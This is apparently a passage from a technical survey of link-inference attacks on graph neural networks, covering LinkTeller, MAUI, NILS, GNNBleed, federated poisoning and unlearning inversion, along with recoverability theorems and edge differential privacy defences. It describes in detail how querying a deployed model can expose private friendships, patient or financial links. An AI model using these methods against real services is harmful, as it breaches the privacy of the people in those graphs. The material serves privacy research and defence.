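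A single threshold works less well on larger graphs, because each neighbour has less influence on a node that has many. If two linked people have ten friends each and none in common, the influence of one on the other is 2/121, or 0.017. If two unlinked people have the same three friends, and those friends know nobody else, the influence is 0.25, about fifteen times higher. Unlinked pairs like this, two steps apart, are the main source of false positives.

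### LinkTeller

LinkTeller, the 2021 attack by Wu and colleagues, was the first to use this idea against GNNs. The attacker submits features for a set of nodes, and the service adds the private edges and returns class scores for every node. The attacker then multiplies one node's features by 1 + Δ, for a small Δ, resubmits everything and divides the change in each node's scores by Δ. The length of each resulting vector is the altered node's influence on that node. Covering n nodes takes n altered queries. The attacker needs no shadow dataset, known links or knowledge of the architecture.

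The attack ranks all pairs by influence and flags the top ones. To decide how many to flag, the attacker has to guess the graph's density, the share of all pairs that are linked.

Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on friendships among Spanish users of the streaming site Twitch and attacked it on the graphs of other countries. They also attacked models for protein interactions (PPI) and for images on Flickr. They drew 500 nodes from each graph and scored all 124,750 pairs, so the precision figures reflect how rare real links are, unlike figures from balanced samples. The table shows results in percent for randomly drawn nodes and an attacker who knows the graph's density.

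| Graph | LinkTeller: precision | LinkTeller: recall | Comparing posteriors: precision | Comparing posteriors: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russia | 71.8 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Twitch, France | 84.1 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPI | 89.5 | 91.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Flickr | 33.8 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison on the Twitch graphs is probably unfair to the similarity method. Wu and colleagues compared posteriors by correlation distance, but the Twitch model has only two classes. With two classes, this distance is 0 if both nodes have the same leading class and 2 if they don't, so it can't rank pairs within a class. PPI has many classes, which avoids this problem, but the similarity method's AUC there was still only 0.64, against 1.00 for LinkTeller.

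The attack still ranks pairs well when the attacker guesses the graph's density wrong. On the Russian graph, guessing twice the true density gave 43.5% precision and 95.0% recall. Precision couldn't exceed 50% because the attacker flagged twice as many pairs as there were links. Guessing half the true density gave 87.9% precision and 48.1% recall, close to the 50% limit on recall when flagging half as many pairs as there are links.

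On all four graphs, recall was lower for nodes with many neighbours than for nodes with few (65.7% against 92.6% on the Russian graph). This fits the dilution in the example of the ten friends. Wu and colleagues suggest that Flickr was harder because the GCN performed poorly on such a sparse graph and may not have learned much from its edges. If so, its outputs would contain little information about them.

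### Doing without the features

*Black-Box Edge Privacy Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (He, King and Huang, 2024) presents MAUI, an attack that doesn't require knowing the nodes' real features. It submits the same made-up features for every node. To test whether node j is linked to node i, MAUI first zeroes the features of every other node that both i and j can influence. It then zeroes j's features too and measures how much i's answer changes. Zeroing the other nodes first gives a cleaner measurement because nonlinear functions such as ReLU let their values mask or magnify j's contribution. This step would make no difference with plain averaging, where the nodes' contributions just add up.

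MAUI also corrects for dilution by dividing each influence on a node by the largest influence on that node. The strongest influence on each node then counts equally, however many connections the node has.

The table gives each attack's average precision, in percent, against a two-layer GCN when the attacker ranks pairs across the whole graph. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each real link in the ranked list. Coauthor-CS links computer scientists who have written papers together. All the attacks use MAUI's correction for dilution.

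| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Coauthor-CS | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing posteriors | 19.7 | 35.1 | 49.1 | 24.2 |
| Comparing features | 23.2 | 39.1 | 76.2 | 24.5 |
| LinkTeller | 62.3 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 65.3 |
| MAUI | 87.3 | 84.2 | 96.2 | 87.4 |

Without the correction, LinkTeller's score on Cora drops from 62.3 to 35.4. Influence doesn't always beat similarity, since comparing raw features did slightly better than LinkTeller on Coauthor-CS. The test leaves out pairs too far apart to influence each other. This helps the similarity methods, because an attacker who only compares answers would have to sort through those pairs too.

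MAUI's main drawback is that it needs two queries for every candidate pair, and He, King and Huang assume that the attacker can send as many as necessary. On Cora the attack took 349 seconds, compared with 12 for LinkTeller. A version that needs fewer queries alters one node at a time and uses the full method only on the most promising pairs. When the task was to find the neighbours of a single node, this version still had an average precision above 90% on five of six graphs.

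### Adding a node

On a social network, users usually can't edit other people's profiles, but they can open an account and send a friend request. *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack* (Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues) uses this kind of access. Its attack, NILS, records the model's answers for a set of nodes, attaches a new node to the target, and queries the set again. The nodes whose answers changed most are the target's suspected neighbours.

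The path 1-2-3-4 shows why this works well. Suppose the nodes have the values 12, 0, 6 and 0, and a fifth node with the value 30 is attached to node 1, the target. After two layers of averaging, node 2's value is 7.33 instead of 4.67, while the values of nodes 3 and 4 are unchanged. The new node is one step further from the other nodes than the target is, so in a two-layer network its influence reaches no further than the target's neighbours, and two-step neighbours no longer cause false positives.

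The GCN rule weakens this advantage slightly because the new edge changes the target's neighbour count, which changes the weights. The answer for node 3 then moves by 0.3, while the answer for node 2 moves by 2.67. With a third layer, the full effect would also reach the target's two-step neighbours.

On random samples from the Twitch graphs, NILS had 99.1% precision and 99.6% recall for France, and 96.4% and 98.3% for Russia. On Flickr it had 99.1% and 95.8%, about three times LinkTeller's figures. On Cora, NILS and LinkTeller did equally well, with precision and recall above 99%, while comparing posteriors reached 86.7% and comparing features 73.6%. These last two scores are far too high for a test on all node pairs, so the Cora samples were probably balanced between linked and unlinked pairs.

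The results depend heavily on the new node's features. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Features of the added node | Twitch, France | Twitch, Russia | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Copied from the target | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| All zeros | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LinkTeller, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

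A profile with every attribute switched on is easy to notice. A copy of the target's profile is less conspicuous, but on the Twitch graphs it did about as well as LinkTeller or slightly worse, so the gain there comes from the extreme features. On Flickr, adding a node helps whatever its features are. These scores are somewhat optimistic because Zari and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. A real attacker who doesn't know the links can't do that and would have to estimate the number of neighbours.

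They also propose a defence based on a variant of edge differential privacy. It limits how much the model's outputs can change when somebody adds one node with one edge, as the attacker does. Protecting a node together with all its edges would require more noise and reduce accuracy further. They add the noise with LapGraph, which Wu and colleagues introduced with LinkTeller. LapGraph perturbs the adjacency matrix while keeping the number of edges roughly the same. On average, the defences made the attack 71.9% less effective and reduced the model's utility by 3.2%. If the 71.9% reduction applies to F1 scores near 1, the attack would still score about 0.28, which is much better than guessing on a sparse graph. The guarantee also weakens if an attacker adds many nodes.

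### Seeing only one's own nodes

LinkTeller, MAUI and NILS all assume that the attacker can read the model's answers for the nodes under investigation, which a hospital or bank would be unlikely to allow. *GNNBleed* (Song, Kabir and Mehnaz, 2025) assumes that users can query only nodes they control. Users can add these nodes, change their features and link them to others. In one example, a healthcare provider registers a new patient, who makes an appointment with another provider. The first provider then watches the model's predictions for that patient to learn about the second provider's connections.

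One form of the attack uses the size of the changes in the answers to estimate how close two nodes are. The other looks at the pattern of changes across the classes, on the grounds that a message reaches nearby nodes in a consistent form. To set a threshold, the attacker estimates how many neighbours the target has and flags that many candidates.

Other people may also change the graph during the attack. If a stranger's new connection changes an answer, an attacker who simply compares answers before and after their own change would mistake the stranger's effect for their own. Song and colleagues tested their attack against four architectures on seven fixed graphs, including Flickr, LastFM and Twitch, and on changing graphs that included flight and financial data. The attack's F1 was at least 0.8 on the fixed graphs and at best 0.8 on the changing ones, where earlier methods, including LinkTeller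 and posterior similarity, reached about 0.2.

### When the signal fails

All these experiments require a service that recomputes its answers after a change instead of returning stored predictions. He, King and Huang note that Amazon's Neptune documentation explains how a customer can change node features and get a new prediction, but this works only if Neptune runs the model live. The service must also add the private edges itself, because if the attacker supplies the edges, a change can travel only along links the attacker already knows. The researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, so their results don't show how many commercial services meet these conditions.

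Ordinary preprocessing can also make LinkTeller much less accurate. Many models first rescale each node's features, for example so that they add up to 1. LinkTeller multiplies all of a node's features by the same number, which then has no effect. With feature normalisation, its average precision at finding a node's neighbours on Cora fell from 77.7% to 23.4%. MAUI avoids the problem by setting features to zero.

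The evidence on how attention affects these attacks is mixed. A graph attention network (GAT) learns to compute the weight a node gives each neighbour from the nodes' features, so altering a feature changes both the weights and the values they multiply. A neighbour with little weight has little influence. Against a three-layer GAT on PPI, LinkTeller's precision was only 12.7% and its recall 12.8%. But He, King and Huang found that LinkTeller did better against two-layer GATs than against two-layer GCNs on five of six graphs. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference either, since both teams report that their attacks still worked on three-layer GCNs.

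Max-pooling keeps only the largest value among a node's neighbours for each feature, so a small change to any other neighbour's value does not affect the result. In tests on GraphSAGE with max-pooling, LinkTeller's average precision at finding a node's neighbours was 44.4% on Coauthor-CS, compared with 88.2% on a GCN. MAUI scored 100% on four graphs but 41.2% on Coauthor-CS, where comparing posteriors scored 63.4%.

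GraphSAGE can use a random sample of each node's neighbours. If the service draws a new sample for every query, the sample may omit the altered neighbour, and answers will vary even when the input hasn't changed. The attacker would have to repeat each query and average the results, which uses more of the query budget.

### Poisoned federated training

In federated training, several organisations build a model together without sharing their data. Each trains on its own records and sends the resulting weights to a server, which averages them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues show in *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) that one participant can use this process to find links between records, including links between its own records and other participants'.

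The attacker corrupts the training data or updates for one node and compares the model's answers for other nodes before and after. The attacker can give the node a wrong label, which requires only control of local data and query access. A second method is to alter the local training updates to increase the model's error on that node, which goes beyond black-box access because it requires access to the shared weights. On CiteSeer, the second method had 91% precision and 92% recall. In most settings, both methods had higher precision than LinkTeller and the original link-stealing attack.

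Influence is harder to interpret here than in the earlier experiments. A change to a feature at query time cannot affect nodes beyond the network's reach, but a change made during training alters weights that apply to every node, so answers for distant nodes can change too. Yang and colleagues expect these effects to be small and suggest attacking when training has almost finished and the weights would otherwise change little.

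### Checking whether deleted edges are gone

People may ask a company to delete a record of a friendship or a purchase, which is an edge in the graph used to train its model. Retraining the model without that edge takes a lot of computation when the graph is large, so researchers have developed edge unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to remove the edge's effect. Link inference can help check whether the unlearning worked.

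Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, try to recover deleted edges from a model that has been adjusted to forget them. An attacker who had saved the model's answers from before the deletion could look for nodes whose answers changed, but their attack, TrendAttack, doesn't need the earlier answers. It relies on the model becoming less confident about nodes next to a deleted edge, a pattern they observed and support with a theoretical argument. TrendAttack combines these drops in confidence with the similarity between nodes' answers. It uses a separate threshold for deleted edges because their endpoints may no longer have very similar answers. TrendAttack outperformed existing attacks on four datasets, but the attacker also needs the nodes' features, part of the remaining graph and a shadow dataset.

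Developers of unlearning methods have usually checked the model's accuracy instead. A method that did nothing could pass this test, because deleting many edges may barely lower accuracy or may even raise it. In *Lethe*, a benchmark covering 15 methods, D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) retrained a GCN on the citation graph DBLP after deleting half its edges, and accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 82.3%. On a graph of computer products, deleting a fifth of the edges raised accuracy from 79.7% to 81.6%.

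*Lethe* runs three inference attacks, including LinkTeller and posterior similarity, to test whether they can distinguish deleted edges from pairs that were never linked. It also separates edges with many alternative routes around them from more isolated edges, which D'Angelo and colleagues expect to leave a stronger trace in the model. Some methods failed systematically against the attacks when certain edges were deleted.

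An AUC above 0.5 doesn't prove that the model retains information about a deleted edge. Former friends are often still alike and often still share friends, so similarity and two-step influence can reveal the old link even after complete retraining. A low LinkTeller score doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. Once the owner removes an edge from the graph, a change to one node's input can't travel along it, even if traces of the edge remain in the weights. The fairest comparison is with a model retrained without the edge. If an attack does better against the adjusted model than against the retrained one, the unlearning was incomplete.

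## Theorems on when edges can and cannot be recovered

When an attack misses edges, either the method is weak or the model's outputs don't contain enough information for any method to succeed. These explanations are hard to distinguish by experiment, but mathematics sometimes makes it possible. The limits in the next two subsections include some simple unpublished calculations, which readers can check by hand.

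### Too many graphs for the answers to tell apart

Cora has 5,278 edges among 3,665,278 pairs of nodes. There are about $2^{57{,}400}$ ways to choose that many edges, so singling out one graph takes about 57,400 bits of information. A hard label is one of seven classes, so it carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 7 = 2.81 bits, and the labels of all 2,708 nodes carry at most about 7,600 bits. Many graphs must therefore produce the same labels. If every graph of this size were equally likely, an attacker who saw one round of labels would identify the right one with probability at most 1 in $2^{49{,}800}$, whatever the method.

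An attacker can escape this bound in several ways:

- **More detailed answers.** Full posteriors have room for far more than 57,400 bits. Even posteriors rounded to two decimal places could carry over 80,000. With one decimal place the ceiling is about 44,000, which is again too low. Real answers carry less than these ceilings, because most of the possible combinations never occur.
- **Altered queries.** Each new round of labels can add up to 7,600 bits, so eight rounds could be enough in principle. Repeating an identical query adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer.
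- **Prior knowledge.** Real graphs are not equally likely. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to two graphs needs only one more bit.

The bound also concerns recovery of the whole graph. It doesn't rule out an attacker ranking linked pairs above most unlinked ones, which is enough for a high AUC.

Murphy, Lizotte and colleagues (2025), in *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks*, put this kind of limit in a general form. Let $H(G)$ be the number of bits needed to identify the graph and $I(G;X)$ the number that the data $X$ provide about it. Then any reconstruction method fails to recover the exact graph with probability

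$$p_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(G;X)+1}{H(G)}$$

For Cora and one round of labels, this gives a failure rate of at least 87%. The direct count above gives a much stronger bound, but the formula also works when some graphs are more likely than others. Murphy and colleagues call the ratio $I(G;X)/H(G)$ the reconstructability of the graph. They warn that a value of one half doesn't mean half of the edges are recoverable, since one bit may determine several edges.

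Suppose a noisy detector reports a link in 40% of checks if the link exists and in 20% if it doesn't. By Murphy and colleagues' formula, eight reports in 20 checks raise the probability that the link exists from 50% to 89%. For a random pair in Cora, which starts with a 0.14% chance of being linked, the same reports raise the probability to only about 1.2%. If the two reporting rates were equal, no number of checks would change the probability.

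### Different graphs with identical answers

If two graphs produce exactly the same outputs, no amount of numerical precision can tell them apart. For example, six nodes with identical features can be linked in a ring or as two separate triangles. In both graphs every node has two neighbours and all the values start out equal, so every node computes the same result in each layer. A GCN therefore returns identical outputs for all six nodes in both graphs. Plain averaging is even less informative, because the average of identical values is that same value on any graph.

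The Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older method for telling graphs apart, fails on this pair for the same reason. It gives every node a colour, then repeatedly recolours each node based on its own colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. Two graphs that end up with different colour counts must be different, but matching counts are inconclusive. *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (2022) credits Xu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues, both in 2019, with proving that message-passing GNNs can't distinguish any two graphs that this test can't.

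Varied features only sometimes help distinguish graphs. Suppose the features around the ring are A, B, C, A, B, C, and each triangle contains one A, one B and one C. In both graphs, every node then has one neighbour with each of the other two features, so the outputs match again. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) proves that, for certain other pairs of graphs made of rings, any colouring with more than one colour separates them.

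An attacker who can alter a feature can break the tie. The table shows how much each answer changes when the attacker raises node 1's feature by 1 in a two-layer averaging model.

| Graph | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring 1-2-3-4-5-6 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Triangles 1-2-3 and 4-5-6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Altering a node has exactly zero effect on the outputs of nodes that are more steps away than the model has layers, because a change travels only one step per layer. *GRAIN* (2025), a study of reconstructing graphs from training gradients, proves this for GCNs and GATs. With one layer of averaging, only the outputs of the altered node and its neighbours change, so altering each of Cora's nodes in turn would reveal every edge, provided the outputs were precise enough to show the changes.

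What an attacker learns from altering a node depends on which node it is. Suppose six nodes form either a ring or two triangles, and a seventh node is linked to all six. Altering the seventh changes the six nodes' answers equally, so it doesn't show which arrangement they form. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) uses this construction as a counterexample and notes that marking one of the six does separate the graphs. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (2025) builds a larger pair, also from triangles and six-node rings, that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can't separate even after any single node is marked. That result applies to graphs with unnamed nodes, though. An attacker who queries nodes by name has more information, because they also learn which nodes responded.

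These ties hold for every method of analysing the outputs, but only for models of this type. *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) describes a network that passes messages between edges and uses information about triangles. It can distinguish two graphs in which every node has six neighbours and belongs to six triangles, because in one of them some edges belong to fewer triangles than others. A model that distinguishes graphs better can also reveal more about a private graph.

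### Why comparing embeddings works on sparse graphs

The attacks that compare two nodes' answers did well on homophilic graphs, which suggests that they need linked nodes to have similar features. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, proved that they don't. In their setting, the attacker sees only embeddings and flags a pair as linked if the cosine similarity is above a threshold. The theorem assumes that:

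- each pair of nodes links independently, and no node has more than about log n neighbours on average, up to a constant factor, in a graph of n nodes
- the features are random numbers unrelated to the edges
- the model averages over neighbours L times and applies a weight matrix, with no nonlinear function
- the embeddings are very wide, and the weights don't stretch some directions much more than others.

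Then, with probability at least $1 - 2/n^2$, there is a threshold that catches every edge and wrongly flags at most this share of the unlinked pairs:

$$\frac{(C \log n)^{2L}}{n}$$

Here C is a constant. The share shrinks towards zero as the graph grows.

The proof relies on the fact that two random vectors with d entries are almost perpendicular when d is large, with a cosine similarity typically within about 1/√d of zero. Each embedding is an average of the feature vectors of nearby nodes, so two embeddings are noticeably similar only if their averages share some nodes.

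In a one-layer model where every node has three neighbours, each embedding averages four vectors, the node's own and its neighbours'. Two linked nodes with no common neighbours share two of the four vectors, their own, so their similarity is about 0.5. Two unlinked nodes have a similarity of about 0.25 if they have one common neighbour and about 0 if they have none. But unlinked nodes with two common neighbours also have a similarity of about 0.5, so the attack wrongly flags them as linked. Such pairs are rare in a large sparse graph.

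The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because unlinked pairs greatly outnumber edges. The number of false alarms it allows per node grows like $(\log n)^{2L}$, while the number of real neighbours grows no faster than $\log n$. The false-alarm rate can therefore vanish and the AUC approach 1 while most flagged pairs are wrong. This is an upper bound on false alarms, so actual results may be better.

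For a two-layer model on a graph the size of Cora, setting C to 1 gives a bound of 144% of the unlinked pairs, which guarantees nothing. The theorem would also require embeddings roughly 30 trillion numbers wide. Wu and colleagues call the width requirement a by-product of their proof, and their simulations support this. They tried widths from 4 to 2,048 and depths from one to ten layers on random graphs of up to 1,000 nodes. Recovery was nearly perfect with wide embeddings and few layers, but worse otherwise.

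### Why it fails on dense graphs

Wu and colleagues also proved that the same attack fails on a type of dense graph. The nodes are split into K equal groups, and two nodes link with probability p if they share a group and q otherwise. Because p stays fixed as the graph grows, each node's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of nodes. For any threshold, the false-positive and false-negative rates sum to more than some positive constant, however large the graph and however wide the embeddings.

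The simulations used three groups, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.05. In such a graph with 3,000 nodes, two members of the same group have about 95 neighbours in common, give or take nine by chance. A link between them adds only two shared vectors, their own, which is too few to detect against that variation.

The attacker can still tell which nodes belong to which group. Flagging every pair within a group would find 75% of the links in this example, but 70% of the flagged pairs would be unlinked, and the AUC would be about 0.74. In the simulations, the attack's performance had a clear limit at nearly every width and depth. With more groups, the graph becomes sparser and the attack works better.

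This limit applies to one method. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could provably succeed on dense graphs, but one can for the simplest model, which has one layer of averaging. Altering each node in turn reveals every edge, however dense the graph is. In the example, a neighbour's embedding moves by about 1/400 of the alteration, which is detectable if the service returns precise numbers.

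An attacker who can't alter anything may also succeed if they know the features and the weights, and if the embeddings have at least as many entries as the graph has nodes. The averages then form a system of linear equations that normally has exactly one solution, which gives every edge. Neither attack contradicts the theorem, which covers only attackers who apply a threshold to similarity.

### Tests on real graphs

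Wu and colleagues then ran the similarity attack on eight real graphs, using 128-dimensional embeddings. The table gives AUCs for a two-layer GCN. Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages, and Actor is a heterophilic graph of film actors.

| Graph | Features alone | Embeddings, untrained GCN | Embeddings, trained GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.462 | 0.873 | 0.794 |
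| Chameleon | 0.552 | 0.879 | 0.823 |
| Actor | 0.447 | 0.871 | 0.785 |
| Amazon products | 0.520 | 0.996 | 0.945 |
| Cora | 0.803 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| CiteSeer | 0.874 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| PubMed | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.892 |
| Reddit | 0.959 | 0.973 | 0.951 |

On the first four graphs, comparing features predicts edges about as well as guessing, but the embeddings reveal a lot about them, which is the theorem's main prediction. The untrained networks are the most convincing evidence. Their weights are random and have learned nothing about the graph, so the extra information must come from mixing values along the private edges when the model computes its answers. Training made the attack less accurate on all eight graphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that training makes the weights more lopsided, and the theorem's last condition limits how lopsided they can be.

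The embeddings don't always add much. On PubMed the trained model improved on the features by only 0.016, and on Reddit it did slightly worse than the features.

These results seem to conflict with the measurements of Zhou and colleagues, in which a GCN's predictions on Cora revealed less about the edges than the raw features did. There are several differences between the experiments:

- **Width.** Wu and colleagues compared embeddings with 128 entries, while the other team's hidden layers had 16 and its predictions on Cora had seven. For random vectors, the typical chance similarity is 0.09 with 128 entries, 0.25 with 16 and 0.38 with seven. A similarity of 0.5 between linked nodes stands out clearly in the first case but not in the last.
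- **Similarity measure.** Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so it avoids the bias towards confident predictions in Zhou and colleagues' inner product.
- **Architecture.** On Actor, Wu and colleagues' attack scored 0.785 against a trained two-layer GCN but 0.664 against a trained two-layer GAT. Zhou and colleagues likewise found large differences between GCN and GPR-GNN.

The similarity measure probably accounts for much of the gap. In the original link-stealing study, He et al. had only seven-entry posteriors for Cora and still reached an AUC of 0.929 with correlation distance. An attacker with a good similarity measure can therefore infer many links from narrow outputs. No experiment has varied output width, similarity measure and architecture separately on the same trained models, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

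### What deeper layers still carry

*Beyond Homophily*, the 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues, also contains theorems that don't depend on a similarity threshold. The most general is a ceiling on every attack. If $K$ stands for everything the attacker knows, including the weights if the attacker has them, and $\hat A$ is the attacker's guess at the adjacency matrix $A$, then

$$I(A;\hat A) \le I(A;K)$$

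Processing data can't create information about the graph that the data didn't already contain. The formula applies equally to attackers who compare the model's answers, alter features or search using its weights. It doesn't give the size of the limit on what they can learn, which nobody can compute for a real graph.

Another theorem compares two runs of the same model on the same random features, one with the real graph and one with the attacker's guess, with both graphs held fixed. The mutual information between the two runs' values can't rise from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its values from the previous layer's. This gives an attacker a reason to match early layers as well as final outputs, as the paper's MC-GRA attack does. The theorem is easy to misread as proof that deeper layers reveal less about the edges.

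But the theorem doesn't measure how much a layer reveals about an unknown graph, and that amount can increase with depth. The input layer adds nothing about the edges for someone who already knows the features. The private edges first enter in layer one, and every later round of message passing uses them again. The final classifier in the models that Zhou and colleagues study doesn't use the graph, so it can't add information about the edges. Predictions therefore can't contain more of that information than the last hidden layer, and hard labels can't contain more than posteriors.

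Zhou and colleagues also prove that if a guessed graph nearly always reproduces the real graph's hidden layers, after rounding, it must share a minimum amount of information with the real graph. This minimum depends on how much the hidden layers vary from one possible graph to another. For the ring and the two triangles with identical features, the hidden layers don't vary, so whichever graph the attacker guesses matches perfectly, and the minimum is zero.

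### What class labels still carry

To study labels, Zhou and colleagues assume that the probability of a link depends only on the classes of the two nodes. An attacker who knows the link rate for each pair of classes can then use the labels to find the link probability for every pair of nodes, and these probabilities contain everything the labels reveal about the edges. An attacker who notes only whether two nodes share a class loses some of this information, unless all same-class pairs have one link rate and all different-class pairs have another, which is rare in real graphs.

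Mistakes in the labels reduce the information further. Suppose there are C equally common classes and each label is wrong with probability ε, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes. The labels then keep at most this fraction of the information:

$$\left(1-\frac{C}{C-1}\,\varepsilon\right)^2$$

With seven classes and 80% accuracy, the fraction is 59%. The theorem treats predicted labels as copies of the true ones with random errors. But a GNN computes its predictions from the private edges, so its mistakes can also contain information about those edges. For example, a wrong label may show that most of a node's neighbours belong to another class. So the bound may be too low for a real GNN's labels.

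An accurate model can't avoid revealing something. Let $X$ be the features, $Y$ the true classes and $H$ the values that the model computes. If $H$ captures everything that the edges add to the features for predicting the classes, then

$$I(A;H \mid X) \ge I(A;Y \mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the information that edges and classes share beyond what the features already reveal. If edges help to predict the classes, a model that makes full use of the edges must carry at least that much information about them, whatever its architecture or training method. Real GNNs don't meet this condition exactly. Zhou and colleagues report that GNNs were roughly 70% to 85% accurate on the graphs they tested, and a model that uses the edges less can reveal less about them.

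For graphs without features, they also derive a minimum for this unavoidable leakage:

$$I(A;Y) \ge 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta^2$$

Here α is the chance that two random nodes share a class, and Δ is the link rate within classes minus the rate between classes. Because Δ is squared, homophily and heterophily of equal strength have the same minimum. If Cora had no features and seven equal classes, about 0.8% of same-class pairs and 0.03% of other pairs would be linked, and the formula would give a minimum of only about 0.00002 bits for the whole graph. The proof counts the information from only one pair of nodes, so it shows that the leakage is above zero but gives little indication of its size. The paper's numerical examples also need checking, because the stated lower bound for Texas (0.00011) is higher than the stated exact value (0.000068), which is impossible.

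Suppose an attacker knows the class of every paper in Cora and that 81% of edges join papers of the same class. If the classes were equal in size, the attacker would still lack about 48,900 of the 57,400 bits needed to specify the edges. An owner who publishes only correct classes therefore reveals something useful about many edges but leaves most of the graph undetermined. Most of what an attacker could learn beyond that comes from details in the model's outputs that aren't needed for correct classification.

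## Defences that hide edges: noise with a guarantee and changes without one

The owner of a GNN can hide edges by adding enough random noise to limit how well any attack can work, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This usually makes the model less accurate. The owner can instead change the graph, the training or the outputs so that known attacks work poorly, but the only evidence for these defences comes from the attacks that researchers have tried on them.

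### What edge differential privacy promises

Edge differential privacy compares two graphs, G and G′, that differ in a single edge. Let M be any randomised procedure that uses the graph, such as training a model and answering queries with it. M satisfies (ε, δ)-edge differential privacy if, for every such pair of graphs and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(G)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(G')\in S] + \delta$$

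A smaller ε means stronger protection. The allowed failure probability, δ, is zero in the simplest methods and tiny in the others.

The definition leads directly to a limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker looks at the output and decides whether two people are linked. Let S be the outputs that lead the attacker to say yes, G the graph with the link and G′ the graph without it. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR), so

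$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Swapping the two graphs and considering the outputs that lead to a no gives a second limit, $1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR}) + \delta$.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of links. With ε = 7, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1,097, so the first limit is above 100% and the second is 99.9%.

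These limits hold however much computing power the attacker has, and even if the attacker knows every other edge. They don't prevent guesses based on other information. A model that never uses the edges satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but its answers can still show that two people are alike and therefore more likely to be friends.

### Flipping entries of the adjacency matrix

The simplest private method, which the LinkTeller researchers call EdgeRand, flips the adjacency matrix entry for each pair of nodes with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. An entry is then $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to stay the same as to flip, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. The owner trains and runs the GNN on the noised matrix. Nothing done with that matrix afterwards can weaken the guarantee unless the owner consults the original again.

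The table shows the average effect on Cora, which has 5,278 edges and 3,660,000 unlinked pairs.

| ε | Chance of a flip | True edges kept | False edges added | Share of edges that are real | Highest certainty about a pair first rated 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 3,859 | 984,000 | 0.4% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 7.6% | 4,878 | 278,000 | 1.7% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 5,243 | 24,500 | 18% | 99.3% |
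| 7 | 0.09% | 5,273 | 3,330 | 61% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5,276 | 1,230 | 81% | 99.97% |

Strong guarantees hurt accuracy because Cora is sparse. At ε = 1, an average node has about three real neighbours and 727 false ones. Averaging over all of them gives every node nearly the same value, so message passing destroys information. At ε = 8, an average node has about four real neighbours and one false one, and the model can still learn from the graph. But the last column shows that someone who already suspects a particular link could then become almost certain of it.

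EdgeRand reduces accuracy less on a dense graph. In *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025), Fu and colleagues applied it with ε = 7 to a two-layer GCN. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 74.0% on Cora, but only from 90.7% to 89.1% on Emory, a social network in which 3.2% of all node pairs are linked. On Emory, flipping adds about 11,600 false edges to 425,000 real ones.

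A private GNN also has to be more accurate than a model that ignores edges, since that model has perfect edge privacy and needs no noise. This can be difficult. In the inductive link-stealing experiments on Cora, even an unprotected GNN was only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that ignored edges.

### Removing false edges after the noise

LapGraph, the LinkTeller researchers' other method, adds random noise to every entry and keeps only the highest ones. This solves the density problem, since the graph has about as many edges as before, but many of those edges are false. With ε = 6 on Cora, about 1,940 of the 5,278 edges it keeps would be real. Measurements of how much accuracy the model loses vary widely. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* reports that LapGraph with ε = 6 cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 79.3% to 30.2%,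 while Fu and colleagues measured 61.6% with ε = 7.

In *EdgeRefine*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to choose the surviving edges more carefully. The graph's owner flips entries as in EdgeRand and sends the result to a server. The server estimates how likely each edge is to be real from the Jaccard similarity of its endpoints, which is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number that either has. It then ranks the pairs and keeps a fixed number of edges. Most of these come from the noised graph, and the rest restore links that the flipping may have deleted. For a GCN on Cora with ε = 2.5, Ding and colleagues report accuracy 19.7% higher than the best earlier private methods and close to that of a model without noise.

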